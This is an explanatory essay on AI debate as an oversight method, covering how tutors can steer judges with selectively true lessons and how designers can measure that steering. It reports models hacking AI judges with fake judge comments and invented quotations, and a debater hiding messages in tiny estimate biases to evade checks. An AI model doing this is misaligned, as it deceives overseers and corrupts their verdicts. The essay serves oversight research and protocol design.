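An entirely true lesson can teach a judge every concept a question needs and still leave the judge leaning towards the wrong verdict. Steering means shaping a lesson to produce that lean. Because reviewers can check each statement, a teacher who wants to steer undetected will do better to choose which true statements to include than to invent false ones.

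### Six choices in every lesson

An honest teacher faces the same choices as a dishonest one, so a slanted lesson doesn't prove bad intent. For each side in the kidney-stone case, the table gives a choice that favours it.

| Choice | Favours A | Favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Confounding | The risks of dividing data into small groups |
| Examples | Totals that hide a difference in difficulty | Splits that hide a real benefit |
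| Analogy | A race in which one runner has a hill to climb | An election, where every vote counts equally |
| Order | Misleading totals first, exceptions at the end | Misleading splits first, exceptions at the end |
| Name | "Comparing like with like" | "Slicing the data" |
| Omission | Variables that the treatment changes | Variables that influence who gets which treatment |

The choice of concept probably matters most, because it determines which comparison the judge will consider careful. Names can have some of the same effect. "Comparing like with like" sounds fair and "slicing the data" sounds like cheating, though both describe dividing the same table by stone size. The order of teaching also matters, because people fit later material into the framework they already have. Dishonest debaters gained an advantage this way in OpenAI's physics debates.

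### Two true lessons with opposite results

Here is a short lesson that favours A.

> A total can mix easy cases with hard ones. In a made-up example, two ferry companies each make 100 sailings. Heron makes 80 of them in storms, and Gull makes only 20 in storms. Heron is on time for 95% of its calm sailings and 60% of its stormy ones, compared with 90% and 50% for Gull. Yet Gull has the better total, 82% against 67%, because it sails in fewer storms. The weather is a confounder, and a confounder can make the better option look worse. To compare the companies fairly, we need to look at calm and stormy sailings separately.

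And here is one that favours B.

> If results are divided into enough groups, the weaker option will probably look stronger in some of them. Chance also has more influence on each group than on the whole, because the group is smaller. Dividing results can even hide a real benefit. Suppose a trial randomly gives half of its cyclists a new helmet and half an old one, and the new helmet prevents many severe injuries. Among cyclists with severe injuries, the recovery rate is the same for both helmets, and likewise among those with mild injuries. Comparing the helmets only within those groups would show no difference. The totals show the benefit because they count every cyclist.

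Every statement in both lessons is true, and neither mentions kidney stones. A judge who has read about the ferries will treat stone size like the weather in that lesson and choose A. A judge who has read about the helmets will notice that A's debater has divided the patients, that one of the resulting groups has only 80 people, and that the totals favour B. That judge will probably choose B and think it the careful choice.

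The ferry lesson happens to lead the judge to the right answer here, but it is no more complete than the helmet lesson. In the version where the rows record infection after the operation, a judge who had been taught only the ferry lesson would split the table and wrongly choose A.

A comprehension check with paired questions would catch both lessons, since readers of either would get one question in each pair wrong. A teacher who expects such a check has to cover both rules and can steer the verdict only in smaller ways. Suppose the lesson explains both rules fairly, then spends a page on confounders that nobody recorded, such as the surgeon's experience. Everything in the lesson is true and relevant, and the judge passes the check. But when B's debater asks who performed the operations, the judge gives that doubt far more weight than it otherwise would. The check misses this because the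 judge still answers all of its questions correctly.

### Why learners don't notice what is missing

People usually assume that a teacher has shown them everything important. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, using preschool children and a toy with several functions. Glessmer (2015) reports in *Can there be "too much" instruction?* that 85 children took part in four groups. For the first group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked, demonstrated one function and exclaimed that this was how it worked. The second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult was interrupted. The third saw the function set off by an adult who seemed unfamiliar with the toy, and the fourth saw no demonstration.

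Children who had received the complete lesson played mostly with the function they had seen, while the others explored more widely. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that teaching makes learning efficient, because children waste less effort on irrelevant actions, but makes them less likely to discover anything new.

The children were reasoning sensibly. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule has an important exception, and that a helpful teacher would mention an exception 90% of the time if there were one. If the lesson mentions none, the chance that one exists falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. But if the teacher would hide any exception that hurt their side, the judge learns nothing from the omission, and the chance should stay at 50%. A judge who mistakes a partisan for a helpful teacher will therefore be much too sure that the rule has no important exception.

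A suspicious judge could treat every omission as a warning, but spotting one requires knowing what the lesson might have included, and the judge lacks that knowledge.

The interrupted demonstration suggests a simple remedy. Those children had seen as much as the taught group but had reason to expect more. A lesson could likewise end by telling the judge that it is incomplete and that the debaters may add cases. Nobody has tested this on judges, and adults may be less trusting than preschoolers or may skip the warning.

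### Persuasion by interpretation

Even a judge who has all the facts needs an account of how they bear on the question. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer such accounts. They call each account a model, but we use "interpretation" to avoid confusion with AI models. An interpretation assigns a probability to the known data under each possible answer.

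In their theory, the listener adopts the interpretation that best explains the data and then updates by Bayes' rule. If the listener starts with even odds, an interpretation's fit is

½ × P(data if A is better) + ½ × P(data if B is better).

The table uses invented numbers for a judge who has seen all the kidney-stone figures. Each row is an interpretation somebody offers, and each fits better than the one before.

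| Interpretation | P(data if A is better) | P(data if B is better) | Fit | Resulting belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 90% |
| From B's tutor | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Reply from A's tutor | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Reply from B's tutor | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 36% |
| "These figures prove nothing" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The judge starts with the correct interpretation and gives A a 90% probability. This interpretation fits the data poorly because it leaves much of the detail to chance, such as the size of the gaps between treatments. B's tutor can look at the figures first and supply a reason for each one. The judge finds this more convincing and lowers A's probability to 25%. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a wrong interpretation often persuades people in this way, and those who know the correct one are most likely to be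 misled when it fits the data poorly.

Competition between persuaders doesn't protect the judge, because an interpretation that moves people a long way can't also fit the data very well. If an interpretation leaves the judge with belief q in A, its fit equals ½ × P(data if A is better) / q. No probability exceeds 1, so the fit is at most 1/(2q). An interpretation that brings the judge to 90% can have a fit of at most 0.56, while one that leaves the judge at 50% can have a perfect fit. Rivals who keep offering better-fitting interpretations therefore push the judge back towards the starting belief, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe as competition tending to neutralise the data.

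Opposing interests therefore protect the judge less when tutors teach new concepts than they do in Milgrom and Roberts' theory of hidden facts. A judge who starts out 90% confident in the right answer could end up guessing after lessons from rival tutors.

How much this matters depends on whether judges choose the interpretation that best fits the data they are shown. Many probably do when they have only one table to consider. But a judge can also ask what an interpretation predicts about cases its author hasn't seen. An interpretation built around the kidney-stone figures will predict those cases badly, because it explains chance features of the figures as well as their causes. This is a good reason to fix definitions before anyone sees the data and to teach with several unrelated tables.

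A lesson can also both help and steer the judge. In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into two parts. The information component is what the listener would gain by switching from their own interpretation to the true one. The framing component is the further change from using the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one. Suppose judges are right 50% of the time without a lesson, 75% after the best available lesson and 60% after the tutor's. The tutor's lesson then has an information component of +25 points and a framing component of −15. Designers whose trial compared it only with no lesson would see a 10-point gain and miss the steering.

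### Winning honestly while conveying something else

A debater may have goals beyond winning the verdict. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and the bridge is in fact unsafe. The honest debater could prove this in many ways, but picks evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about safety, but also forms an opinion about the owners, whose conduct the two systems never debated.

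Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use this example to separate two goals. The task objective, Φ, is what the protocol rewards, such as winning. The latent objective, Ψ, is anything else the debater wants from the exchange. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the importance of the latent objective, while keeping its expected performance on the task above some acceptable level. The danger exists whenever several strategies would succeed at the task and have different side effects.

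A correct answer can convey more than what was asked. Suppose there are 100 boxes, half on the left and half on the right. Four contain prizes, with either three on the right and one on the left, or the reverse. An AI asked to find a prize opens boxes at random until it finds one, then reports that box. Its answer is always correct, but the box will be on the right 75% of the time if most prizes are there and only 25% of the time otherwise. Anyone who sees the answer therefore gets evidence about which side has more prizes, even though nobody asked that. If the AI chooses which side to search first, it can use its correct answers to send any message it chooses.

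Holland and colleagues prove a similar result for debate with cross-examination. Alice and Bob dispute the outcome of a long computation, parts of which depend on human judgment. At each of T steps, Alice states the probability that the step's outcome is 1 rather than 0. If Bob thinks her estimate is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge checks that estimate against a sample of human judgments. Everyone works from samples, so the rules must tolerate small errors.

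Alice uses that tolerance by adding a small amount Δ to every estimate if some hidden hypothesis is true and subtracting Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is larger when an error at one step can do more damage to the final result, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the computation ends in "yes". The amount of information the debate record reveals about the hypothesis is at least on the order of Δ²T, where T is the length of the debate, until the hypothesis is fully revealed.

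At d = 150, the smallest value the theorem allows, Alice can shift each estimate by up to 0.04 percentage points, which nobody would notice, and Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. That is far more steps than a person could read in a debate, but not an unusual number for a computation.

#### A check for persistent bias

The proposed remedy lets Bob also challenge Alice's last W estimates as a group, by claiming that they lean in one direction. The judge then averages the differences between her estimates and the human judgments, which cancels most of the honest error but leaves any steady bias. Holland and colleagues prove that an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, but an Alice who shifts every estimate by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a bias of 1/(16d).

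Catching a bias half as large takes a window four times as long, and the judge has to do the extra checking. The check also detects only a bias in a constant direction, so an Alice who switched direction in a pattern a reader could decode would presumably pass. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied. Their theorems concern what a reader could in principle work out from the debate, not what a person would notice or believe. The hidden hypothesis might also be true and worth knowing.

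A tutor has the same kind of freedom. Its task objective might be the judge's score on the comprehension check, which many different lessons would satisfy, and its latent objective might be the verdict. The remedy applies to tutors better than the theorem does, because designers can look for a slant across many lessons. If six of the ten examples in one lesson favour the verdict the tutor might prefer, that is weak evidence of a slant, since ten coin tosses give six or more heads 38% of the time. If 600 of 1,000 examples across a hundred lessons do so, chance is not a plausible explanation. Finding a slant this way requires someone to classify all the examples and correctly guess what the tutor prefers.

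### How persuasive AI is

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes two experiments from 2025 on AI persuasion in politics. Lin and colleagues measured how conversations with an AI affected voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effects of different models and prompting strategies on the political attitudes of British adults. Stafford concludes that language models are persuasive and welcomes this.

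A steered lesson might move people more than a political conversation does, though neither experiment tested this. Many voters already have opinions to defend, whereas a judge has no opinion and needs one, so they read the lesson closely for most of an hour. The judge also doesn't know there is anything to resist.

More fundamentally, this evidence is about changes in political preferences, which have no correct answers, so it can't show whether persuasion made people more or less accurate. A persuasive tutor could be very good at teaching the truth.

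### What AI learns from trying to convince a judge

Training experiments have answer keys. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not learn during the experiment. In one version, the model was rewarded for convincing the judge that its solution was right. In another, a copy of the model also critiqued the solution, and its reward rose as the judge's belief in the solution fell.

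Without a critic, the model learned to hack the judge, or earn approval by exploiting the judge's mistakes. It wrote fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, and a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because designers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

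These results depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long texts and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. This trade-off is a problem for anyone who wants debaters to teach, because the lesson on confounders takes several hundred words.

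Four other findings bear on tutors, although none of these models was teaching anyone.

- Rewards overrode instructions. One version of the critic had orders to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training and rarely by the end, when it behaved just like a critic with orders to attack. Telling a tutor to be neutral will not keep it neutral if its reward depends on the verdict.
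- Knowing the truth was easier than getting it across. When the experimenters rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too erratic or too stubborn.
- Tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. The experimenters suggest that a judge makes the same mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A tutor that found a persuasive trick in lessons on statistics could probably use it in lessons on biology.
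- A weaker judge needed more debate. When the experimenters stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Giving the other side a reply made up for much of the damage, though that side also learned to shout in capital letters.

The result looks more hopeful than that of the earlier experiment, in which a critic praised an answer and then denounced it in the last turn. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems it was given, so it had less mathematics to learn.

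*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence that a better judge is harder to fool. Wang trained very small models on school mathematics with various AI judges. With a three-billion-parameter judge, approval of one model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge from the same family, approval rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at the start were fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). The larger judge still made basic mistakes, such as accepting a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

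If the same holds for people, a good lesson defends against manipulation by making the judge better. But twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and model, and a larger model is not equivalent to a person who has read a lesson. The experiments also measured approval of answers. None had an AI write a lesson and then rewarded it for the judge's verdict, which is the experiment that designers of oversight protocols most need.

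### Safeguards before the debate

#### A blind tutor

A tutor that hasn't seen the kidney-stone figures can't build an interpretation around them, so it loses the advantage in fit. But it can still steer the judge if it knows what kind of verdict to aim for. Aina, an economist, extends the theory of Schwartzstein and Sunderam to persuaders who don't know what the listener will observe. Such persuaders can supply several interpretations in advance, and the listener adopts one after seeing the evidence.

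Suppose a tutor wants judges to approve the AI's answers. It might teach that a short answer can mean the AI has found the decisive point, and that a long one can mean it has been thorough. Both statements are true, but together they give the judge a reason to approve any answer, short or long. Reviewers can require the tutor to present every interpretation with its opposite, so that the judge also learns that a short answer may skip a step and a long one may hide a mistake.

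Blinding also has the cost that the tutor may leave out the distinction the judge needs.

#### A frozen and reviewed lesson

If the designers fix the text before the debate, every judge gets the same lesson. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader with several listeners does better by tailoring a private message to each one. A public lesson has to work on everyone, and a slant that persuades one judge may put off another. Fixing the text also lets reviewers know exactly what to check.

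Reviewers are better at spotting false sentences than missing ones, because an omission gives them no sentence to check. One remedy is for each reviewer to list the cases the lesson should cover before reading it. If each has an even chance of listing a particular case, three reviewers working separately will all miss it one time in eight. If three expert reviewers spend two hours each, they add about seven seconds of reviewing time per verdict when judges use the lesson for 3,000 verdicts, but six hours when judges use it for only one.

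The judge can no longer ask questions and get a personal answer. The designers can partly make up for this by adding questions and answers to the shared text, after another review, so that a tutor never explains anything to one judge alone.

#### The opponent's counterexample

Either debater could be allowed to add one case to the lesson. B's debater would add the helmet case to the ferry lesson, and A's debater would do the reverse. A counterexample is better protection than a rival interpretation because the judge can work through it. It only has to show that a rule in the lesson gives the wrong answer in at least one case, and it doesn't have to fit the disputed figures.

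A counterexample, like the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested, will probably help only if the judge checks it instead of trusting it. The counterexample should therefore include numbers, and the judge should have to calculate the answer before reading on.

Debaters will also abuse the right to raise exceptions to a lesson. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. A losing debater could add a strange exception to make a sound lesson look unreliable. A referee can reject any case that doesn't change the answer the lesson would give, which takes the referee's time but hardly any of the judge's.

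The greater weakness is that debaters correct only the omissions that hurt them. A neutral reviewer has to look for the rest, such as the shock wave treatment that did better than both A and B.

#### Two independent lessons

Two tutors who work separately may leave out different things. If each has a 30% chance of omitting a key exception and their mistakes are unrelated, both will omit it 9% of the time. If they are copies of one model, the figure could be close to 30%. For a judge who gives thirty verdicts, a second 50-minute lesson adds less than two minutes per verdict.

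Asking the judge which lesson is better would be unwise. When Kenton and colleagues had their judge pick the better of two solutions, the model learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Tutors who compete for the judge's preference would also have a reason to outdo each other on fit. It would be better for an editor to compare the two lessons before the judge sees either. Wherever they differ, the editor finds out why and adds what is missing. The judge then reads only one lesson, and the editor does the extra work.

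### Juries

Several judges may resist steering better than one. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can exploit a judge who makes systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes debate by jury as a partial remedy, but warns that a jury can amplify an error its members share.

Simple arithmetic shows both effects. The table gives the chance that a majority is right when jurors vote independently.

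| Each juror's chance of being right | One juror | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 29% |

A lesson that moves jurors from the top row to the bottom row lowers a single judge's accuracy by 30 points and a seven-person jury's by 58.

Jurors' errors also tend to coincide. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for AI judges that applies to any panel. If each of K jurors errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the share who err is

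ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

Seven jurors are equivalent to seven independent jurors when ρ = 0, to 1.75 when ρ = 0.5, and to one when ρ = 1. When ρ = 0.5, no jury of any size is equivalent to more than two independent jurors. In the experiments, the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes.

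Majority votes helped the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but those people had not all read the same lesson beforehand. A shared lesson can easily correlate a jury's errors, whether or not the tutor intends it.

Letting judges on a panel persuade each other may make this worse. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of an AI model to reach a consensus, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Accuracy fell from 93% to 82% on panels where most judges had started with correct beliefs. Collecting votes separately seems safer.

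Giving more weight to confident jurors could favor those whom a steered lesson had misled most. After a debate, more confident people were more often right. People in the experiment were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or above. But a one-sided consultant raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, and a steered lesson could do the same.

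The designers can reduce the correlation by varying what jurors learn. Suppose four jurors read a lesson by one tutor and three read a lesson by another, which could be an AI from a different developer or a human expert. If the vote splits along those lines, that suggests the lessons caused the split. The designers should then treat the question as unsettled and examine the lessons, because the majority reflects only how many people read each one. Varying the lessons doesn't help if both tutors use the loose definition of a confounder.

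Juries also take a lot of people's time. At 13 minutes per verdict, including a share of the lesson, a jury of seven takes 91 minutes. For training data, it would usually be better to have seven people each judge a different question, and to keep juries for a sample of the questions or for single decisions where a mistake would be serious.

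## Testing the protocol before relying on it

Blind tutors, frozen lessons and counterexamples may not prevent all steering. Designers can measure how much remains by running a trial on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't.

### Four groups of judges

The designers collect debates like the kidney-stone one. In half of them, the judge should split the table into subgroups, and in the other half, the totals give the right answer. The designers then recruit people who don't understand confounding and randomly assign each person to one of four arms.

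1. No lesson: the judge reads an unrelated text of the same length.
2. Neutral lesson: the tutor gains nothing from either verdict.
3. Right-side lesson: the tutor wants the judge to choose the right answer.
4. Wrong-side lesson: the tutor wants the judge to choose the wrong answer.

Every judge then reads a debate and gives a verdict. The partisan tutors work under the same safeguards as in the real protocol, because the designers need to know how much steering gets past those safeguards. In this trial, the comprehension check comes after the verdict, since its questions could teach something to judges who had no lesson. The analysis includes every verdict, even those from judges who fail the check, because dropping them would remove the weakest judges from the arms with lessons and make the lessons look more effective than they are.

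| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Neutral lesson minus no lesson | The benefit of teaching |
| Right-side lesson minus neutral lesson | How far a partisan can push judges towards the truth, beyond what a fair lesson achieves |
| Wrong-side lesson minus no lesson | Whether a hostile lesson is worse than none |
| Right-side lesson minus wrong-side lesson | The steering gap |

The steering gap is the difference in accuracy between judges taught by the right side and judges taught by the wrong side. It is zero if accuracy doesn't depend on which side taught the judge, and 100 percentage points if judges always choose their tutor's side.

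In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered two-choice quiz questions, either alone or while chatting with an AI model that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. They were right 70.2% of the time alone, 82.4% when the AI argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The gap between the last two was 27.3 points, compared with 15.6 points for paid human persuaders. The experiment only approximates a test of the protocol, because the persuaders weren't teaching a concept and nobody argued against them.

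The problem persists even when an opponent argues the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, the experimenters had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon or length. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side had it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), a difference of about 17 points between debates where it helped the right side and debates where it helped the wrong one. The experimenters had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the right side spoke first but 41% when it spoke second, so a trial of lessons should balance speaking order in every arm.

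### How many judges the trial needs

Suppose the designers expect a neutral lesson to raise accuracy from 60% to 70%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the lesson does nothing. With one verdict per judge, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

judges, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 judges per arm and 1,412 in all. Detecting a rise to only 65% would take about 1,470 per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter 0.5% level for novel claims, which brings the original 353 to about 600.

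A trial of an oversight protocol needs enough judges for statistical power, because its results feed into a go or no-go decision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI helps people should favor rich description over statistical power, but its reason is that nobody is using those studies to make a single decision of that kind. The designers of a trial should still ask judges to explain their verdicts, since the percentages won't show why a lesson failed.

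#### Several verdicts from each judge

Verdicts by the same judge tend to be right or wrong together, much like the verdicts of jurors who read the same lesson. If each judge gives m verdicts and the correlation between them is ρ, each arm needs

353 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

judges. A lesson that works on only some people makes ρ large. If half of the judges learn the concept and are right 90% of the time while the others guess, ρ is about 0.19.

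| Verdicts per judge | Judges per arm, ρ = 0.05 | Judges per arm, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 6 | 74 | 118 |
| 10 | 51 | 99 |
| 30 | 29 | 80 |

At ρ = 0.2, each arm needs at least about 71 judges, however many verdicts each judge gives. If the lesson and check take 90 minutes and each verdict takes ten, the judges' total time is lowest at six verdicts each, about 295 hours per arm. One verdict each would take 588 hours, and thirty would take 520.

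All four arms should use the same large set of questions, because in the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, differences between questions produced about nine times as much variance in the judges' answers as differences between judges did. The detective debates came from only four stories, so their result may not hold for other stories.

A single judge can supply verdicts for both partisan arms. The ferry lesson, which taught judges to split tables, is a right-side lesson when the table should be split and a wrong-side lesson when the totals are right, so a judge who reads it can then be shown both kinds of table. This saves the judge's time, but judges may grow suspicious as they go. In the quiz experiment, Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that people followed the AI about one percentage point less often with each question. The designers should withhold feedback until the end and check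 whether the first verdicts differ from the later ones.

### Reading the results

Here are invented results for 353 judges per arm, with one verdict each.

| Arm | Passed the check | Gave the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 12% | 60% |
| Neutral lesson | 74% | 71% |
| Right-side lesson | 70% | 79% |
| Wrong-side lesson | 69% | 55% |

The neutral lesson raised accuracy by 11 points (95% interval 4 to 18), so teaching helped. The steering gap was 24 points (17 to 31). Judges passed the check about equally often after either partisan lesson, so the check didn't detect the steering.

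If partisan tutors were on the right side half the time, their judges would average 67%, which is better than judges with no lesson. A trial that pooled all partisan lessons would therefore show a benefit, even though judges given a wrong-side lesson did 5 points worse than judges given none. The interval for that difference runs from −12 to +2 points, so the apparent harm could be due to chance, but it could also be large.

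Now suppose that comprehension rises and accuracy doesn't.

| Arm | Passed the check | Gave the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 12% | 60% |
| Neutral lesson | 81% | 61% |
| Right-side lesson | 79% | 63% |
| Wrong-side lesson | 78% | 59% |

The steering gap is only 4 points, but this isn't reassuring, because a lesson that doesn't affect verdicts can't steer them either. Perhaps the judges also lacked a fact, such as when the doctors measured the stones, and need the full records. Or they may understand confounding but fail to recognise it when a skilled debater argues that it doesn't apply. Their written reasons should help to distinguish these two explanations. The debaters probably didn't teach the concept so well that the lesson had nothing to add, because only 12% of judges without a lesson passed the check after the debate.

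The trial also can't rule out a useful benefit. The interval for the one-point gain runs from −6 to +8.

If accuracy rises and comprehension doesn't, the lesson is probably giving hints.

### Measures already in use

Researchers often test oversight by sandwiching, which uses an AI model that is more capable than a non-expert but less capable than an expert. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the central question as whether a non-expert with an AI and an oversight protocol can perform as well as an expert. If so, experts using the same protocol might be able to supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

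The trial can borrow from sandwiching by adding a group of experts. If experts are right 90% of the time, the neutral lesson in the first set of results closes 11 of the 30 points between them and untaught judges, or 37% of the gap. This comparison shows how much of the gap remains, but it doesn't measure steering. Good settings for sandwiching are also hard to find, so experimenters often hide a story from the judge and treat someone who has read it as the expert.

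Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to relying on judge accuracy at all. Imagine a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually pick the right answer, this would score very well, although nobody is overseeing anything. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

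ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥.

Here p⊤ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, and p⊥ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI argues for it. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A negative value would mean that an AI is more likely to convince the judge when it argues for the false answer.

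A small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and an AI judge used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. A judge who ignored the AI scored 1.24, and one who could question a single consultant scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Questioning the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead, which is another reason to be wary of tutors that talk privately with judges.

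The ASD shows whether training would reward a partisan tutor for being truthful, but designers also need the steering gap to know how much damage an untruthful tutor could do. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time whichever side teaches them. The tutor then wins 70% of the time with the truth and 30% with a falsehood, so the steering gap is zero and treating these shares as probabilities gives an ASD of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If judges are instead right 91% of the time after a right-side lesson and 61% after a wrong-side one, the ASD is log(0.91/0.39), which is also 0.85, but the steering gap is 30 points.

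Both measures work only if the AI argues for the wrong answer as well as it can. If it argues weakly, the protocol will look safe even if it isn't. The designers should reward the tutor that argues for the wrong answer when it wins, let it revise its lessons after seeing which ones work, and try several tutors, including skilled people. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average, since a single serious failure can matter more than many small ones.

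### Judges who know what the AI thinks

People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and a judge who knows the AI's answer may start out believing it. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received guidelines from GPT-4 on what to look into.

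Judges with the guidelines were right 73% of the time, and judges without them 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, judges became more confident in its answer after researching it, and some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought that only 39% of the guidelines for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

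An earlier experiment, which the extended version of *Confirmation bias* describes in full, suggests a partial remedy. In it, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. They were right 71% of the time, again below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but the people who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong.

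These experiments show why accuracy over all questions is a poor guide when the AI is usually right, although they didn't test full debates or lessons. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 75% overall but zero on the questions the AI gets wrong, which are the ones where oversight matters. Today's models are right more often, so deferring to them is even more tempting.

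The trial should report accuracy separately for questions the AI gets wrong, and compare the protocol with always accepting the AI's answer. In real use, judges will often know or guess which side the AI favours, so the designers can tell a random half of the judges in each arm what the AI answered. If the lesson helps only the judges who weren't told, it may not help much in practice.

### Prior knowledge and outside help

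Some judges will already know the concept. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses an influential experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant did better than people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly averaged 4.5 turns of conversation with the AI, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who never consulted it did best. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest.

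A judge who answers the questions they know and defers to the AI on the rest can look like a good overseer. Suppose the judge knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the AI is right on 70% of every kind of question. By deferring on the other 60%, the judge scores 40 + 42 = 82% without assessing any arguments, compared with 70% for the AI alone. This advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the judge does.

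The designers can screen out judges who already pass paired cases and ask the rest for a first answer before the lesson, as Carro and colleagues did before their debates. Random assignment should spread any remaining prior knowledge evenly across the groups.

Judges in the no-lesson arm may still look the concept up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, notes that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours or come across AI-written material in an ordinary web search. Suppose 30% of the untaught judges get a chatbot explanation that works as well as the lesson. Their arm then averages 63% instead of 60%, the apparent benefit shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the trial needs about 710 judges per arm instead of 353. Supervising the sessions would prevent most of this outside help.

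### AI models in place of human judges

A trial with thousands of AI judges would be cheap and could finish in a day. But a model playing a judge who has never heard of confounding may use the concept anyway. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this competence leakage. This leakage would raise accuracy in the no-lesson arm and hide the benefit of teaching.

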